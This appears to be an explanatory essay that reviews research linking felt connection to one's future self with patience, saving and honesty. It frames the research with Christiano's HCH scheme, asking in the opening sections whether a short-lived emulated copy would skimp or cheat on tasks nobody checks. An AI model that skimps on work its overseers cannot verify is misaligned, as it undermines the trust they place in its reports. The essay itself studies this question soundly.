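# Future self-continuity and its link to honest and patient behavior

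## What future self-continuity is and why it matters for a copied person

Future self-continuity is the degree to which people feel connected or similar to their future selves. One thirty-year-old worker may see her retired self as plainly the same person, while another sees hers as a stranger. Psychologists took the idea from philosophy, and since 2009 they have reported that people who feel close to their future selves save more and cheat less. If patience and honesty depend on this connection, they could be affected when a person has hardly any future self to feel connected to. For example, if a computer could run a copy of a careful, honest person, would the copy stay careful and honest if it knew it would end within hours, once its task was done?

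### Why the conduct of a copy matters

The question comes out of AI safety research. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an idealized procedure called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano offered this as the most precise way he knew to specify a human's "enlightened judgment".

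Three copies of a person could work out whether a town should repair its old bridge or replace it. The first copy splits this into two questions, how long a repaired bridge would last and what a new one would cost, and gives each to a fresh copy. One reads the inspection records and answers "about fifteen years". The other adds up the builders' estimates and returns a price. The first copy weighs the two answers and makes a recommendation. The other two copies then have no further use, and whoever runs the scheme could end them.

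The first copy never sees the inspection records. It has to trust the figure of "about fifteen years", so its recommendation can be no better than the reading that produced that figure. The scheme delivers Hugh's judgment only if every copy works as well as Hugh would, and this is harder to achieve with more copies. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of skimping, three copies would all do sound work 97 percent of the time, but a thousand copies almost never would. Asking several copies the same question and comparing their answers would catch independent slips, but it would do much less against a cause that all the copies share. They are the same person in the same position, so if knowing that it will end makes one copy careless, it probably makes the rest careless too.

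Christiano's definition requires a perfect imitation of Hugh but doesn't specify how to get one. The most literal way would be an emulated person, a computer simulation of a particular human mind that thinks and acts as that human would. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that such emulations could multiply trusted human thinking during a critical period. As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest brain map to date, described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* in September, covers a male fruit fly, but "we have not uploaded flies" either, as Mineault (2026) put it in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Evidence about how a copy would behave therefore has to come from living people and from argument.

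### Connectedness

The psychologists tested an idea from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He described a person as a series of partly overlapping selves and held that how much a person cares about the future should depend on how strongly those selves are linked. *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, by Bartels and Rips, distinguishes connectedness from continuity. Connectedness is a matter of degree and consists of direct psychological links: the later person remembers what the earlier one experienced, carries out what the earlier one intended, and still holds the earlier one's beliefs and desires. Continuity, in Parfit's sense, is a chain of strong connections. A woman of eighty may remember little of her life at twenty and share few of the aims she had then, so she is only weakly connected to her twenty-year-old self. But she is still continuous with that self, because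 she is strongly connected to herself at seventy-nine, who was strongly connected to herself at seventy-eight, and so on back to twenty.

Psychologists' vocabulary blurs the distinction between continuity and connectedness. Bixter, McMichael and colleagues (2020) point out in *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification* that the label "future self-continuity" borrows Parfit's word for the whole chain, while the studies ask about the direct relation between the present self and the self at one later date. Parfit's word for that direct relation is connectedness.

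Parfit argued in 1976 that people care less about their distant future because fewer of their present hopes, loves and ideals will last until then. Where what matters holds to a lesser degree, he wrote, "it cannot be irrational to care less" (quoted in Bartels and Urminsky, 2011, *On Intertemporal Selfishness*). Many philosophers deny that reason permits this. Bartels and Rips explain Parfit's claim by analogy: reason does not require a person to care about most other people as much as about himself, so it does not require him to care as much about a later self who differs enough from him in personality and values. An experiment can settle whether people in fact discount their later selves in this way, even if philosophers never agree on whether doing so is rational.

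Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, had seen a similar consequence in a short 1736 dissertation on personal identity, and thought it absurd. He was attacking the view, which he traced to John Locke, that today's self and tomorrow's are not strictly the same. Butler argued that if the two are merely alike, today's person has no more stake in what happens to tomorrow's person than in what happens to anyone else. Since everyone plainly does have a special stake in their own future, he concluded that the view must be false. Parfit was less troubled by the consequence and treated it as a matter of degree, with the stake shrinking as connectedness does. The issue is a practical one for a copy, because when it ends, the original, who is extremely like it, lives on, and philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to survival.

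### Circles and ratings

The most common measure of future self-continuity uses pairs of circles. *Future self-continuity* (Hershfield, 2011) describes a version with seven pairs, in which one circle stands for the present self and the other for the self in ten years. The pairs range from not touching to overlapping almost completely, and participants pick the one that best shows how similar the two selves are. A companion item uses the same pictures to ask how connected the selves are. Hershfield and his co-workers adapted the pictures from a scale for closeness to other people, and they deliberately left "similar" undefined to keep the task simple. Bixter and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2019 and found 26 articles with a measure of similarity or connectedness, 20 of which used some version of these circles.

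Bartels and Rips told 39 students at Northwestern University to think of the characteristics that made them who they were, such as temperament, tastes, values and goals. The students then rated how far they would be the same person in 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). The average rating fell as the number of years increased. In a second study, 28 students adjusted the overlap of two circles on a screen instead. The curve was much the same, so the choice between a picture and a number seems to matter little for the averages.

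Differences in how people use the rating scale may matter more. Bartels and Rips warn that one participant may record a large change as a drop of 20 points, while another may record an equally large change as a drop of 8. Comparing one person's ratings for different dates avoids this problem, but much of the research is exposed to it because it compares people who feel close to their future selves with people who do not.

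The circles and the 0 to 100 rating also omit two of the three ingredients that Hershfield counts in a person's relation to the future self. They cover similarity but not vividness (how clearly one can picture that self) or positivity (how much one likes it). Bixter and colleagues point out that a person with chronic pain may feel closely tied to a future self whose condition she dreads, and that someone who has just lost a job may feel the tie strongly but have no clear picture of what is coming. When Bixter and colleagues measured all three ingredients in samples of first-year students, the ingredients correlated but behaved as distinct factors.

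Even people's answers to the two questions that go with the circles do not always match. In *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*, Ganschow, Zebel and colleagues (2024) asked male university students both questions and analyzed the answers separately because they were too weakly related to average. The students role-played a conversation with themselves ten years in the future, and each then chose a new habit to start that week. They were more likely to follow through if their sense of connection to their future self had grown, but less likely if their sense of similarity had grown. These opposite effects may not replicate, since the sample was only 90 students after exclusions and the team had not preregistered its analysis. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that a person can feel connected to a future self he expects to be quite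 unlike him.

Urminsky and Bartels argue in *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation* that people do not treat every change as a loss of self. A woman of eighty differs in nearly every respect from the girl she was at ten, but she may still think of herself as the same person, because changes that people expect and want do little to disturb their sense of who they are. A high school athlete who defines himself by sport can graduate and feel like the same person, while a teammate who thinks of himself mainly as a high school student may not. Someone who looks forward to growing up can therefore give a low similarity score without expecting to become a different person.

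### Delay discounting

Patience needs a measure as well. Delay discounting means valuing a reward less because it comes later, and psychologists commonly describe it with a short formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A / (1 + kD), A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, and V is what the reward is worth to the person now. The discount rate, k, measures how fast the value falls with delay. Suppose the reward is $100 in 30 days and k is 0.01 a day. The denominator is 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.3, so the $100 is worth about $77 now. Someone with this k would accept $80 today in place of the $100 but would turn down $70. At a k of 0.05, the same $100 is worth $40 now. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days, which is 100 days at a k of 0.01 and 20 days at a k of 0.05.

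Researchers work out k from people's choices. In *Virtual reality intervention effects on future self-continuity and delayed reward preference*, a pilot study of people in recovery from substance use disorder, participants chose between a smaller sum now and $100 after a delay of between two days and five years. The immediate offer went down each time a participant took it and up each time they chose to wait. Participants made five choices at each delay, which was enough to approximate the immediate sum they valued as much as the delayed $100.

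The curve drops steeply, then flattens. At a k of 0.01, the $100 loses $23 of its value over the first 30 days of delay and about $14 over the next 30. As a result, people can reverse their preferences. If both payments move 60 days further off, the person who takes $80 today over $100 in 30 days will value the $80 at $50 and the $100 at nearly $53, and will choose to wait. Bartels and Urminsky object that k therefore mixes up how impatient a person is with how inconsistent they are. Bartels and Rips instead report a discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each year of delay. A student who finds $180 in one year and $240 in five years equally good has a discount factor of 0.93. A patient person has a low k and a high discount factor.

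If Parfit's idea describes how people choose, people with a weaker connection to their future selves should have a higher discount rate (k). The idea also extends to honesty if we assume that cheating brings a gain now and leaves the harm, such as guilt or a damaged reputation, to a later self.

### Distance, disbelief and a short future

A high k does not reveal its cause, and a person may give the future little weight for quite different reasons.

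A twenty-year-old student may expect to live to ninety and still feel that the old man he will become is a stranger. The circles and the ratings try to measure how connected he feels to that man, rather than how long he expects to live.

A Buddhist philosopher may hold, as a view about what persons are, that no self persists from one moment to the next. This view applies to tomorrow morning as much as to old age. But someone who accepts it can still expect to keep the same values and habits for decades, and so might well give his future self a rating of 95.

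A woman of eighty-five with ten days to live may feel entirely herself and believe firmly in a lasting soul, but she has little time left. A payment of $100 in 30 days is worth nothing for her own use, however low her discount rate k, though she may want it for her grandchildren. Short horizons also affect whole populations. Hershfield notes that Americans in the early twentieth century spent about two years in retirement on average and had little need to save for it, whereas men now spend about 17 years in retirement and women about 20. The sensible amount to save can change even if people feel the same about their future selves.

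The copy most resembles the woman of eighty-five. It starts with the original's memories, values and beliefs about the self. If asked how similar it will be to itself in an hour, it would presumably answer close to 100. If asked about ten years from now, it would have no future self to rate, unless it counted the original's later self as its own. The time it has left has certainly changed. Research on felt distance bears on its conduct only if knowing that it will end also makes it feel less connected to its future self. Even a copy that felt close to its future self until the last minute might see no point in patience.

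Researchers also disagree about how a weak tie to the future self affects behavior. Some think people wait, save and stay honest partly because they expect to live with the results, so a copy without a later self would lose that reason. A rival view is that a weaker tie reduces selfishness as well as prudence, which might leave a copy more willing to work for others. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) raise this possibility when they ask whether thinking differently about the self could make people less self-interested. Sceptics hold that beliefs about the future self barely affect behavior, so a copy would go on working much as the original does.

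## The case that people save more for a future self who feels close

People may care about a later self only as much as they feel connected to it, and may feel less connected to selves further in the future. If so, they would value a reward thirty years away less than the same reward tomorrow, partly because it will go to someone less like who they are now.

### Connectedness as a weight on the future

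Bartels and Urminsky suggest adding a number for connectedness to the usual models of discounting. This number, c(t), is the share of a person's defining characteristics that she expects to keep after t years. It runs from 0, if she expects to keep none, to 1, if she expects to keep all. In their model, a future benefit that would be worth V to her after ordinary discounting, for risk and the like, is worth c(t) × V.

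Suppose a woman of thirty can spend $1,000 now or invest it until she is seventy. At 3 percent a year after inflation, it would grow to about $3,260. Assume that a dollar does her as much good at seventy as at thirty and that she has no other reason to discount. Let c(40) be the share of what defines her that she expects to keep over those 40 years. If c(40) is 0.5, the $3,260 is worth $1,630 to her today, so she invests. If it is 0.25, the $3,260 is worth only $815, so she spends the $1,000. She is indifferent when c(40) is about 0.31. A discount rate k estimated from her choices would combine the effect of c(t) with any other reasons to discount, so a woman with a low c(t) would just look impatient.

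Unlike k, c(t) depends on how much a person expects to change rather than on how much time passes. Suppose c(1) is 0.9. If the woman expects a religious conversion during the second year, c(2) might be 0.6, and a benefit would lose a third of its weight if it moved from the first anniversary to the second. If she expects no change that year, c(2) is still 0.9 and the benefit loses no weight from the extra wait.

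Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, insisted that his discount rate applies to the weakening of psychological connections, not to time itself. He thought it would "seldom apply at all over the near future". A man is about as connected to himself in five days as in five minutes, and perhaps in five years too, but much less in fifty years. On this account, connectedness c(t) stays near 1 for a long time before falling. Its decline therefore can't explain why someone takes $80 today over $100 next month, and it would give a copy that runs for an afternoon no reason to be impatient.

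### Why Parfit thought it need not be irrational

Parfit argued that a person may rationally care less about the parts of his future to which he is less closely linked. He was opposing the view that a rational person should be equally concerned about all the parts of his future. He granted, for the sake of argument, that a person can't rationally care less about a pain merely because it comes later, and also that a person must care about his future because it is his. But he held that only psychological links, and the bodily continuity beneath them, make it his, and many of the psychological links weaken over a lifetime. He added that it is not irrational to give an important relation less weight because it has become weaker, as people already do with friendship.

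The natural reply is that the old man will be just as much *him*. Parfit agreed, but thought this was too shallow a truth to settle anything. All of a man's relatives are equally his relatives, including distant cousins and, given evolution, birds, but his cousins can't demand as large a share of his estate as his children get. The reply works for people who think identity is an all-or-nothing fact over and above the links. Parfit believed most people think this, and did not try to change their minds in this paper.

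Parfit argued that a person can rationally care less about a future self to whom he is less connected. He also did not call it irrational to believe that any actual life contains enough connectedness to deserve full concern throughout. A man who feels remote from his old age but saves for it anyway is therefore consistent with Parfit's view. His case would count only against the psychologists' further claim that people do care less when they feel less connected.

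Parfit gives the example of a young man who spends money that would have done him more good in old age. The young man knowingly acts against his own best interests, but he is not necessarily irrational. Parfit still deplored such conduct. He suggested that the objection to it might have to rest on morality instead of prudence, so that imposing a large burden on one's later self for a small gain now would be wrong rather than foolish.

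Discounting of this kind can also cost a person money. Suppose a man gives a weight of 0.5 to himself in 30 years and 0.4 to himself in 35. He holds a promise of $115 in 35 years, which is worth $46 to him today. He would pay a small fee to exchange it for $100 in 30 years, which is worth $50. Thirty years later, the $100 is due immediately and the $115 is due in five years. He gives a weight close to 1 to himself in five years, so he now prefers the $115 and pays a second fee to switch back. He has paid two fees and holds the same promise he started with. A follower of Parfit could answer that each exchange served the man who made it, and that selves who differ enough are like two people with different interests. But that answer will satisfy only people who already doubt that a life has a single set of interests.

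### Do people who feel closer wait longer?

Shane Frederick, a decision researcher, published the first direct test in 2003. As Bartels and Rips describe it, participants rated how similar they were to themselves at dates such as 5, 10 and 20 years away, and named the sum at each date that they would value as much as $100 tomorrow. If feeling close to a future self makes people more patient, those who felt most similar to themselves in 20 years should have asked for the least money to wait that long. At most delays the correlation was negligible, and one later reviewer concluded that Parfit's idea does not describe how people discount future rewards.

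Bartels and Rips reanalyzed Frederick's data, comparing each person's answers across dates instead of comparing people with one another. The typical participant now showed an almost perfect relation, in which the more connectedness dropped by a given date, the less of its value the money kept (median r = -0.91, where r runs from -1 to 1 and 0 means no linear relation). This is less impressive than it looks, because nearly everyone feels less similar to more distant selves and nearly everyone wants more money for a longer wait, so the two will move together whether or not one causes the other. Bartels and Rips concede that anything else that changes with delay along a similar curve, such as how long the time feels, would probably fit the data about as well.

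In a study of 39 students by Frederick's critics, students tended to discount more steeply over intervals in which they expected to change more (median within-person r = -0.65). Between students, the relation was weak and reached significance only for the five-year delay. In the critics' second study, 28 students also chose between extra good days at work in different years. A good day can't be saved like money, so wanting it early means wanting to enjoy it early. The median within-person correlations ranged from -0.36 to -0.45 for both money and good days, but only two of the 24 correlations between people came near significance. Frederick's result therefore holds for the question he asked, and his critics' data mostly agree with it.

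Bartels and Rips ran three more experiments, using fictional characters, to separate the effect of personal change from the effect of delay. Each character went through an upheaval, such as a religious conversion, and the researchers varied how far in the future it came. Participants then decided when the character should receive benefits or bear costs. They preferred benefits before the upheaval and costs after it. Discounting by connectedness, c(t), implies this pattern, but discounting for delay alone does not. However, the participants were choosing for someone else and had been told explicitly about the upheaval. They may have reported what seems sensible for a person about to change, which might not be how they would treat themselves.

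*Don't stop thinking about tomorrow* (Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues, 2009) found that people who felt closer to their future selves tended to make more patient choices. (Ersner-Hershfield is Hal Hershfield's earlier surname.) Sixty-five Stanford students picked the circles that showed how similar they felt to themselves in ten years. At least a week later, they made 21 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum after 10 to 75 days. Students who had felt more similar chose to wait more often (r = 0.42), as did those who had felt more connected (r = 0.30). In a second study, 40 people made such choices for a share of the real money. The correlation with similarity was 0.30, just short of significance on a two-sided test with so few people.

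Two details fit badly with the theory. The first group of students also rated how much they cared about their future selves, and caring did not significantly predict waiting (r = 0.21), even though the theory says connectedness leads to patience through concern. Sixty-five people are too few to rule out a modest link, so this result casts some doubt on the theory but does not refute it. The time scales are a more serious problem. The students rated their connection to themselves in ten years but chose between rewards at most 75 days apart, and Parfit's c(t) would hardly change over 75 days. Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues had practical reasons for the mismatch, since almost everyone would feel similar to themselves in two months and few would wait ten years for $85. But if people who feel close to a distant self also wait longer for next month's money, some more general trait may explain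 both.

In their third study, Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues looked at 155 adults from the San Francisco Bay Area, aged 20 to 86. Those who felt more similar to their future selves reported more assets (r = 0.34). Older people tend to have saved more, and adjusting for age reduced the correlation to 0.23. Similarity had no significant relation to debt (r = 0.08). They note that the cause could run the other way, since someone who expects to be comfortable in ten years may find that future self pleasant to identify with.

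### A national sample

*Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self continuity* (Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel, 2025) is by far the largest test of the link with savings. It analyzes a survey of 6,394 American adults run by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in late 2016. Respondents rated their connectedness to themselves in five years from 0 to 100. The average was 68, half of the respondents answered 80 or more, and the most common answer was 100. Answers bunched at both ends and in the middle of the scale, which makes it doubtful that a rating of 50 means "I expect to keep half of what defines me", as a literal reading of c(t) would require.

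Connectedness ratings rose steadily with age, from an average of 55 among people under 25 to 83 among those aged 75 and over. They also tended to rise with income, from 56 in households earning less than $20,000 to 75 in those earning $150,000 or more. Older and richer people have more savings for reasons unrelated to how they see themselves, so the raw link between connectedness and savings is misleading.

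The survey sorted savings into seven bands, from nothing to $75,000 or more. Before any adjustments, each extra point of connectedness had a coefficient of 0.016 on the savings scale. When Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel adjusted for age, income, education, ethnicity, gender and six financial traits and skills, the coefficient fell by three quarters to 0.004, though it was still statistically significant. The smaller figure could be too low, because they adjusted for the habit of saving. If feeling close to the future self leads people to form that habit, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The figure could equally be too high, since the survey can't have measured every trait that makes people both feel close to their future selves and save more.

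The paper gives two inconsistent estimates of what the coefficient of 0.004 means for saving. It reports that each point of connectedness raises the chance of having at least $1,000 in savings by 0.20 percentage points, and that a standard deviation, or 32.7 points, raises it by 3.4 percentage points. At 0.20 per point, a standard deviation would raise it by 6.5. The smaller estimate is more credible. A footnote about odds ratios suggests a logistic model, in which a coefficient of 0.004 can shift a probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points per point of connectedness, or a little over 3 per standard deviation. On that reading, if two people are alike in everything else the survey measured, the one who rates her connectedness 33 points higher is about 3 percentage points more likely to have at least $1,000 saved.

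Connectedness was unrelated to the propensity to plan (r = 0.01), which the survey measured with statements such as "I set financial goals for what I want to achieve with my money". Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel call this curious, and suggest that people can learn to budget however they feel about their future selves. That may be so, but if people save because they feel close to the person who will need the money, one would expect them to plan for that person too. The researchers could not preregister their analysis because they already knew the dataset, and they accept that being well off may make people feel more connected, rather than the reverse.

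### Changing how connected people feel

An experiment is needed to show the direction of causation, and Bartels and Urminsky ran four in which they tried to raise or lower connectedness. In one, they approached 141 university students a week or two before graduation. Some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. All then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one student would receive their choice. Students who had read about change wanted an extra $67 on average to wait the year, while the others wanted $51. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100 (p = 0.017). In terms of c(t), the first group treated $187 in a year as equal to $120 now, and the second group treated $171 that way, so reading about change reduced the weight of the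 coming year by roughly 9 percent.

People who expect to change may simply be unsure what they will want. To test this, Bartels and Urminsky had 118 young adults make similar choices among certificates for online shops. Half had to choose the shop at once, and half could wait until the certificate became valid. If uncertainty about future tastes were the cause, the freedom to decide later should have weakened the effect of reading about change, but it did not. But each of the four groups had only about 30 people, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

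The next manipulation changed how difficult a task felt, without changing the information people received. Bartels and Urminsky asked 97 students how easily they could think of reasons their identity would stay stable over the next year. One group imagined finding two reasons, which sounds easy, and the other imagined finding ten, which sounds hard and might make people wonder how stable their identity is. Each student then decided when to buy a laptop whose price would fall from $2,000 to $1,000 over twelve months. The two-reason group chose to wait 1.8 months longer. They also discounted money less. For them, a sum due in a year kept 65 percent of its value, compared with 48 percent for the ten-reason group.

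The manipulation check raises a doubt about that experiment. Imagining two reasons rather than ten raised rated connectedness by about half a standard deviation and patience about money by about two thirds of a standard deviation. If the task affected patience only by changing connectedness, its effect on patience should be smaller than its effect on connectedness. The gap could come from noise in a single rating or from chance in a sample this size. The easy and hard versions of the task may also have affected patience in some other way.

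When Bartels and Urminsky repeated the task with 71 adults online, the two-reason group was again more patient over a year, with an average discount factor of 0.66 against 0.54. The difference over one month was not significant, which would fit Parfit's expectation of little discounting over short periods, but the effects at the two delays did not differ reliably from each other. In a final study with no manipulation, 57 students rated their connectedness and, three weeks later, chose between gift cards. The more connected students were more patient (r = 0.29), even after adjustment for five other traits, such as impulsiveness and expected changes in taste.

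These experiments are the best evidence that connectedness causes patience. But they measure patience over a year at most, with gift cards, laptops and hypothetical sums, and in groups of a few dozen people. Most of the p-values lie between 0.01 and 0.05, and a 2015 study by the same two researchers has since failed to replicate.

### Aged faces and the duty to oneself

In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people would save more for retirement after seeing their own faces in old age. They reasoned that people neglect the future self partly because they can't picture it. Fifty young adults put on a virtual reality headset and stood before a virtual mirror for about a minute. Half saw their present face and half saw it aged to about seventy. Everyone then divided an imaginary $1,000 windfall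 among a retirement fund, a checking account, a present for someone special and a fun occasion. Those who had seen the aged face put $172 into retirement, and the others put in $80.

The difference is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52), but it is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in the expected direction (p = 0.035). A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The aged face may also have made people think of old age in general, or helped them guess what the experimenters wanted. Hershfield and colleagues addressed both problems in a second experiment, in which 21 people saw either their own aged face or a stranger's and then made financial choices in what seemed to be a separate study. People who had seen their own face favored the future more (p = 0.056).

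A third experiment showed the faces on a web page, where students dragged a slider to set their retirement contribution. One group saw an aged picture of their own face, which smiled when they saved more and grew sad when they saved less. The comparison group saw their present face, which did the opposite. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the present face discouraging saving as much as from the aged face encouraging it. Hershfield and colleagues report that people who saw their future selves were more inclined to choose later rewards in all four studies. The Money and Pensions Service's evidence summary, *Increasing saving with future self computer aged photos*, calls the samples very small and the findings preliminary. It also reports the researchers' suggestion that the method may have worked partly because it was fun.

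The aged-face studies don't explain why closeness would help. On Parfit's account, a close future self is more nearly *me*, so caring about it is a matter of self-interest. The philosopher Jennifer Whiting objected in 1986 that people make sacrifices for their friends without thinking their friends are themselves, and could care about their future selves in the same way. In *You Owe It to Yourself*, Bryan and Hershfield saw that the two accounts predict different responses to persuasion. If closeness works through self-interest, people who feel close to their future selves should respond best to an appeal to their long-term interest, but if it works like friendship, they should respond best to a reminder that their future self depends on them.

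Bryan and Hershfield tested two messages on 185 Stanford employees who were saving no more than 10 percent of their salaries for retirement. One message appealed to their long-term interest. The other described their responsibility to a future self who was "completely dependent" on them. The university's benefits office later supplied their actual saving rates. Overall, neither message increased saving more than the other. Among people who felt close to their future selves (one standard deviation above the average), the predicted rise in the saving rate was 0.97 percentage points with the responsibility message and 0.12 with the self-interest message. Among people who felt distant, the effects of the two messages did not differ significantly.

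Bryan and Hershfield calculate that saving an extra 0.85 percent of salary would give a 30-year-old man on the median salary almost $69,000 more at 65. The result favors Whiting's account over Parfit's, since the people who felt closest responded as if to a friend in need. But in this experiment, closeness raised saving only in combination with one of two messages. That combination explained about 3 percent of the variation in how much people changed their saving, which is weak evidence for choosing between two theories of the self.

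### Tests with real savers

In *Saving for retirement*, Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) tested the aged faces on a larger scale than the early studies had. They worked with a Mexican pension fund and randomly split all 48,853 of its clients who used a particular savings app into two halves. Each client received eight messages encouraging them to save over August 2018. For one half, the messages linked to a web page where clients could take a selfie, see themselves about 20 years older and read a question about how much they wanted to save so that the person in the picture could live well. The other half received messages that linked straight to the savings page.

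Robalino and colleagues preregistered two main outcomes: whether clients signed up for recurring deposits and whether they made a voluntary contribution of any kind. The invitation to see aged photos made no significant difference to either. The researchers then added one-time contributions, an outcome they say they should have included from the start. In the photo group, 412 clients (1.7 percent) made one, compared with 355 (1.5 percent) in the comparison group. This difference is just statistically significant, but it would not remain so after a standard correction for testing three outcomes.

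About 45 percent of clients in the photo group visited the page and 28 percent took a selfie, so most never saw the photo, which would have diluted any effect on the group as a whole. If all 57 extra contributors came from the 6,843 people who took a selfie, the photo prompted about 8 in every 1,000 people who saw it to contribute. That is still a small effect, given that the photo came with a direct request and a link for contributing.

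The photo group contributed 54 percent more money, about 1.68 million pesos against 1.09 million. Robalino and colleagues estimate from this gap that a national rollout would generate some 470 pesos of saving for every peso spent. They also warn that the totals need caution because so few people contributed, and the same caution applies to the 470 pesos, which is scaled up from those totals. Sending a link costs almost nothing, so a pension fund might reasonably try it even if the true effect is tiny. The trial is much weaker evidence that closeness governs saving, because it did not measure whether the photos made anyone feel closer to the future self and it followed contributions for only a month.

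Kausel, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings*, ran a smaller field experiment with 415 customers of an investment firm. One group read a text about their future selves, another read the same text beside an aged picture of themselves, and a third saw no mention of a future self. Making the future self more vivid strengthened people's intentions to save for retirement, but its effect on how much they invested was modest and did not last.

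## The case that feeling close to the future self keeps people honest

Cheating, like failing to save, brings a gain now and leaves the consequences to a later self. Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson (2012), in *Short horizons and tempting situations*, argued that cheating should therefore tempt people who don't feel that this later self is really them.

### Honesty as concern for a later self

The weight c(t) that Bartels and Urminsky put on future benefits can also apply to future costs. Suppose a lie would bring a student $10 today, but she would later feel guilt as bad as losing $12. If she gives her later self a weight of 0.9, the guilt counts for $10.80 today and she tells the truth. If the weight is 0.7, it counts for only $8.40 and she lies. Lying would make her feel equally guilty in both cases, but in the second she cares less about her later self.

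Hershfield and colleagues add that closeness may help people foresee the guilt. Someone who feels close to her future self can imagine how ashamed that self will be, while someone who sees that self as a stranger may have little idea. Thinking about the future in general should not have this effect, because it doesn't bring to mind the person who will feel the guilt.

They limit their claim to acts that bring an immediate benefit. If a student forges a certificate for a career she will start in ten years, her future self gets the benefit as well as the risk, so a weak connection to that self should, if anything, make the forgery less tempting. They also suspect that the effect is strongest for questionable acts such as small lies, and that an enormous reward or strong public pressure could override it.

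On this account, honesty is a form of prudence, and the person lied to matters only because the liar may later feel guilty or be punished. But someone who refuses to cheat a stranger because it is unfair doesn't need a future self to keep her honest. So the more ordinary honesty comes from prudence, the less reason a copy that is about to end has to be honest.

### Dilemmas and negotiating tactics

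Hershfield and colleagues first asked 147 adults in an online survey what they would do in six business dilemmas. One was whether to vote for a lucrative but environmentally hazardous mine that would earn them a large bonus. Participants who felt more similar to themselves in ten years, as measured by the overlapping circles, made slightly fewer unethical choices (r = -0.17). In a second survey, of 214 adults, the correlation was -0.23. Similarity therefore accounted for 3 to 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

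People in the second survey also reported how similar they felt to themselves ten years ago. Those who felt close to their future selves tended to feel close to their past selves too (r = 0.47), but closeness to the past self was unrelated to answers on the dilemmas (r = 0.00). This is good evidence against the explanation that some people simply like to pick overlapping circles and also like to give respectable answers. It also suggests that a general sense of being a stable person doesn't explain the link between closeness to the future self and those answers.

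Next, 145 adults rated negotiating tactics from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". Hershfield and colleagues analyzed the 13 most widely condemned, such as making false promises, bribing someone for information and trying to get an opponent fired. Again, people who felt closer to their future selves disapproved slightly more (r = -0.17).

This survey also tested whether closeness makes people honest by making them think about consequences. Participants rated how well statements such as "I consider how things might be in the future" described them. If the explanation is right, these ratings should act as a mediator, an intermediate step between closeness and honesty. People who felt closer reported thinking more about consequences (a standardized coefficient of 0.16, which can be read much like r), and people who thought more about consequences were more disapproving (-0.33).

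Multiplying the two coefficients gives about -0.05, or roughly 30 percent of the total link of -0.17. Hershfield and colleagues emphasize that the remaining -0.12 was no longer statistically significant. But it was still most of the link, and the confidence interval for the mediated part only just excluded zero. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the data can't show which attitude came first. Hershfield and colleagues call the finding "by no means conclusive".

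### How to catch a liar

It is easy to say on a questionnaire that lying is wrong. To test behavior, Hershfield and colleagues had 176 Northwestern University students pick circles to show how close they felt to their future selves, then invited those near the top and bottom of the scale to a laboratory session. Eighty-five signed up. Of those who felt close to their future selves, 73 percent came (33 of 45), compared with 50 percent of those who felt distant (20 of 40).

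Hershfield and colleagues count a missed session as a false promise, which seems harsh because a student who meant to come but overslept did not lie when she signed up. Still, of everything they measured, attendance comes closest to doing agreed work without anyone enforcing it, which is what a person would need from a copy.

Thirty of the students who came played a deception game. Each student learned of two ways to split $20 with a partner in the room. Option A gave the student $5 and the partner $15, and option B gave the student $15 and the partner $5. The partner would choose an option without knowing the amounts, relying on a message from the student. The student could truthfully write that A would earn the partner more, or falsely write that B would.

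A student who expected the partner to distrust the message might send the true one as a trick. To rule this out, the experimenters told each student that the partner had already committed to following the message. As far as the student knew, the false message was certain to bring them an extra $10 at the partner's expense, so sending it was a deliberate lie. There were actually no partners, and everyone received $15.

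After Hershfield and colleagues excluded three students who were confused or suspicious, 27 remained. Of the 13 who felt distant from their future selves, 10 lied (77 percent), compared with 5 of the 14 who felt close (36 percent). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but if one of those ten had told the truth, the p-value would have been about 0.08. The study also left out students in the middle of the scale, which makes the difference look larger than it would be among students in general.

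The cheating task is more convincing because it included 117 students from the whole range of the scale. Each had 15 minutes to unscramble eight words in a fixed order, solving each before moving to the next. Students received an envelope with $4 and were supposed to give up 50 cents for each word they failed to solve. At the end, they typed in how many they had solved and took their money. An anonymous code linked each claim to the student's earlier answers.

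The second word was ADELMN, whose only solution is "menald", a word that nobody in a pilot test knew. An honest student could therefore claim at most one word, worth 50 cents. The seventh word, "capric", was just as obscure. Hershfield and colleagues scored a claim of two to six words as cheating once and a claim of seven or eight as cheating twice. The task doesn't require students to admit to cheating, but it can't distinguish a liar from a student who skipped the second word, solved the next three and forgot about the rule.

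Students who felt closer to their future selves cheated less (r = -0.33). The single question with circles predicted cheating nearly as well as a personality scale of honesty and humility (r = -0.35). When Hershfield and colleagues adjusted for self-control and six broad personality traits, the coefficient for closeness shrank from -0.33 to -0.25 but remained significant (p = 0.008). This is the best single piece of evidence linking future self-continuity to honesty, though it is only correlational.

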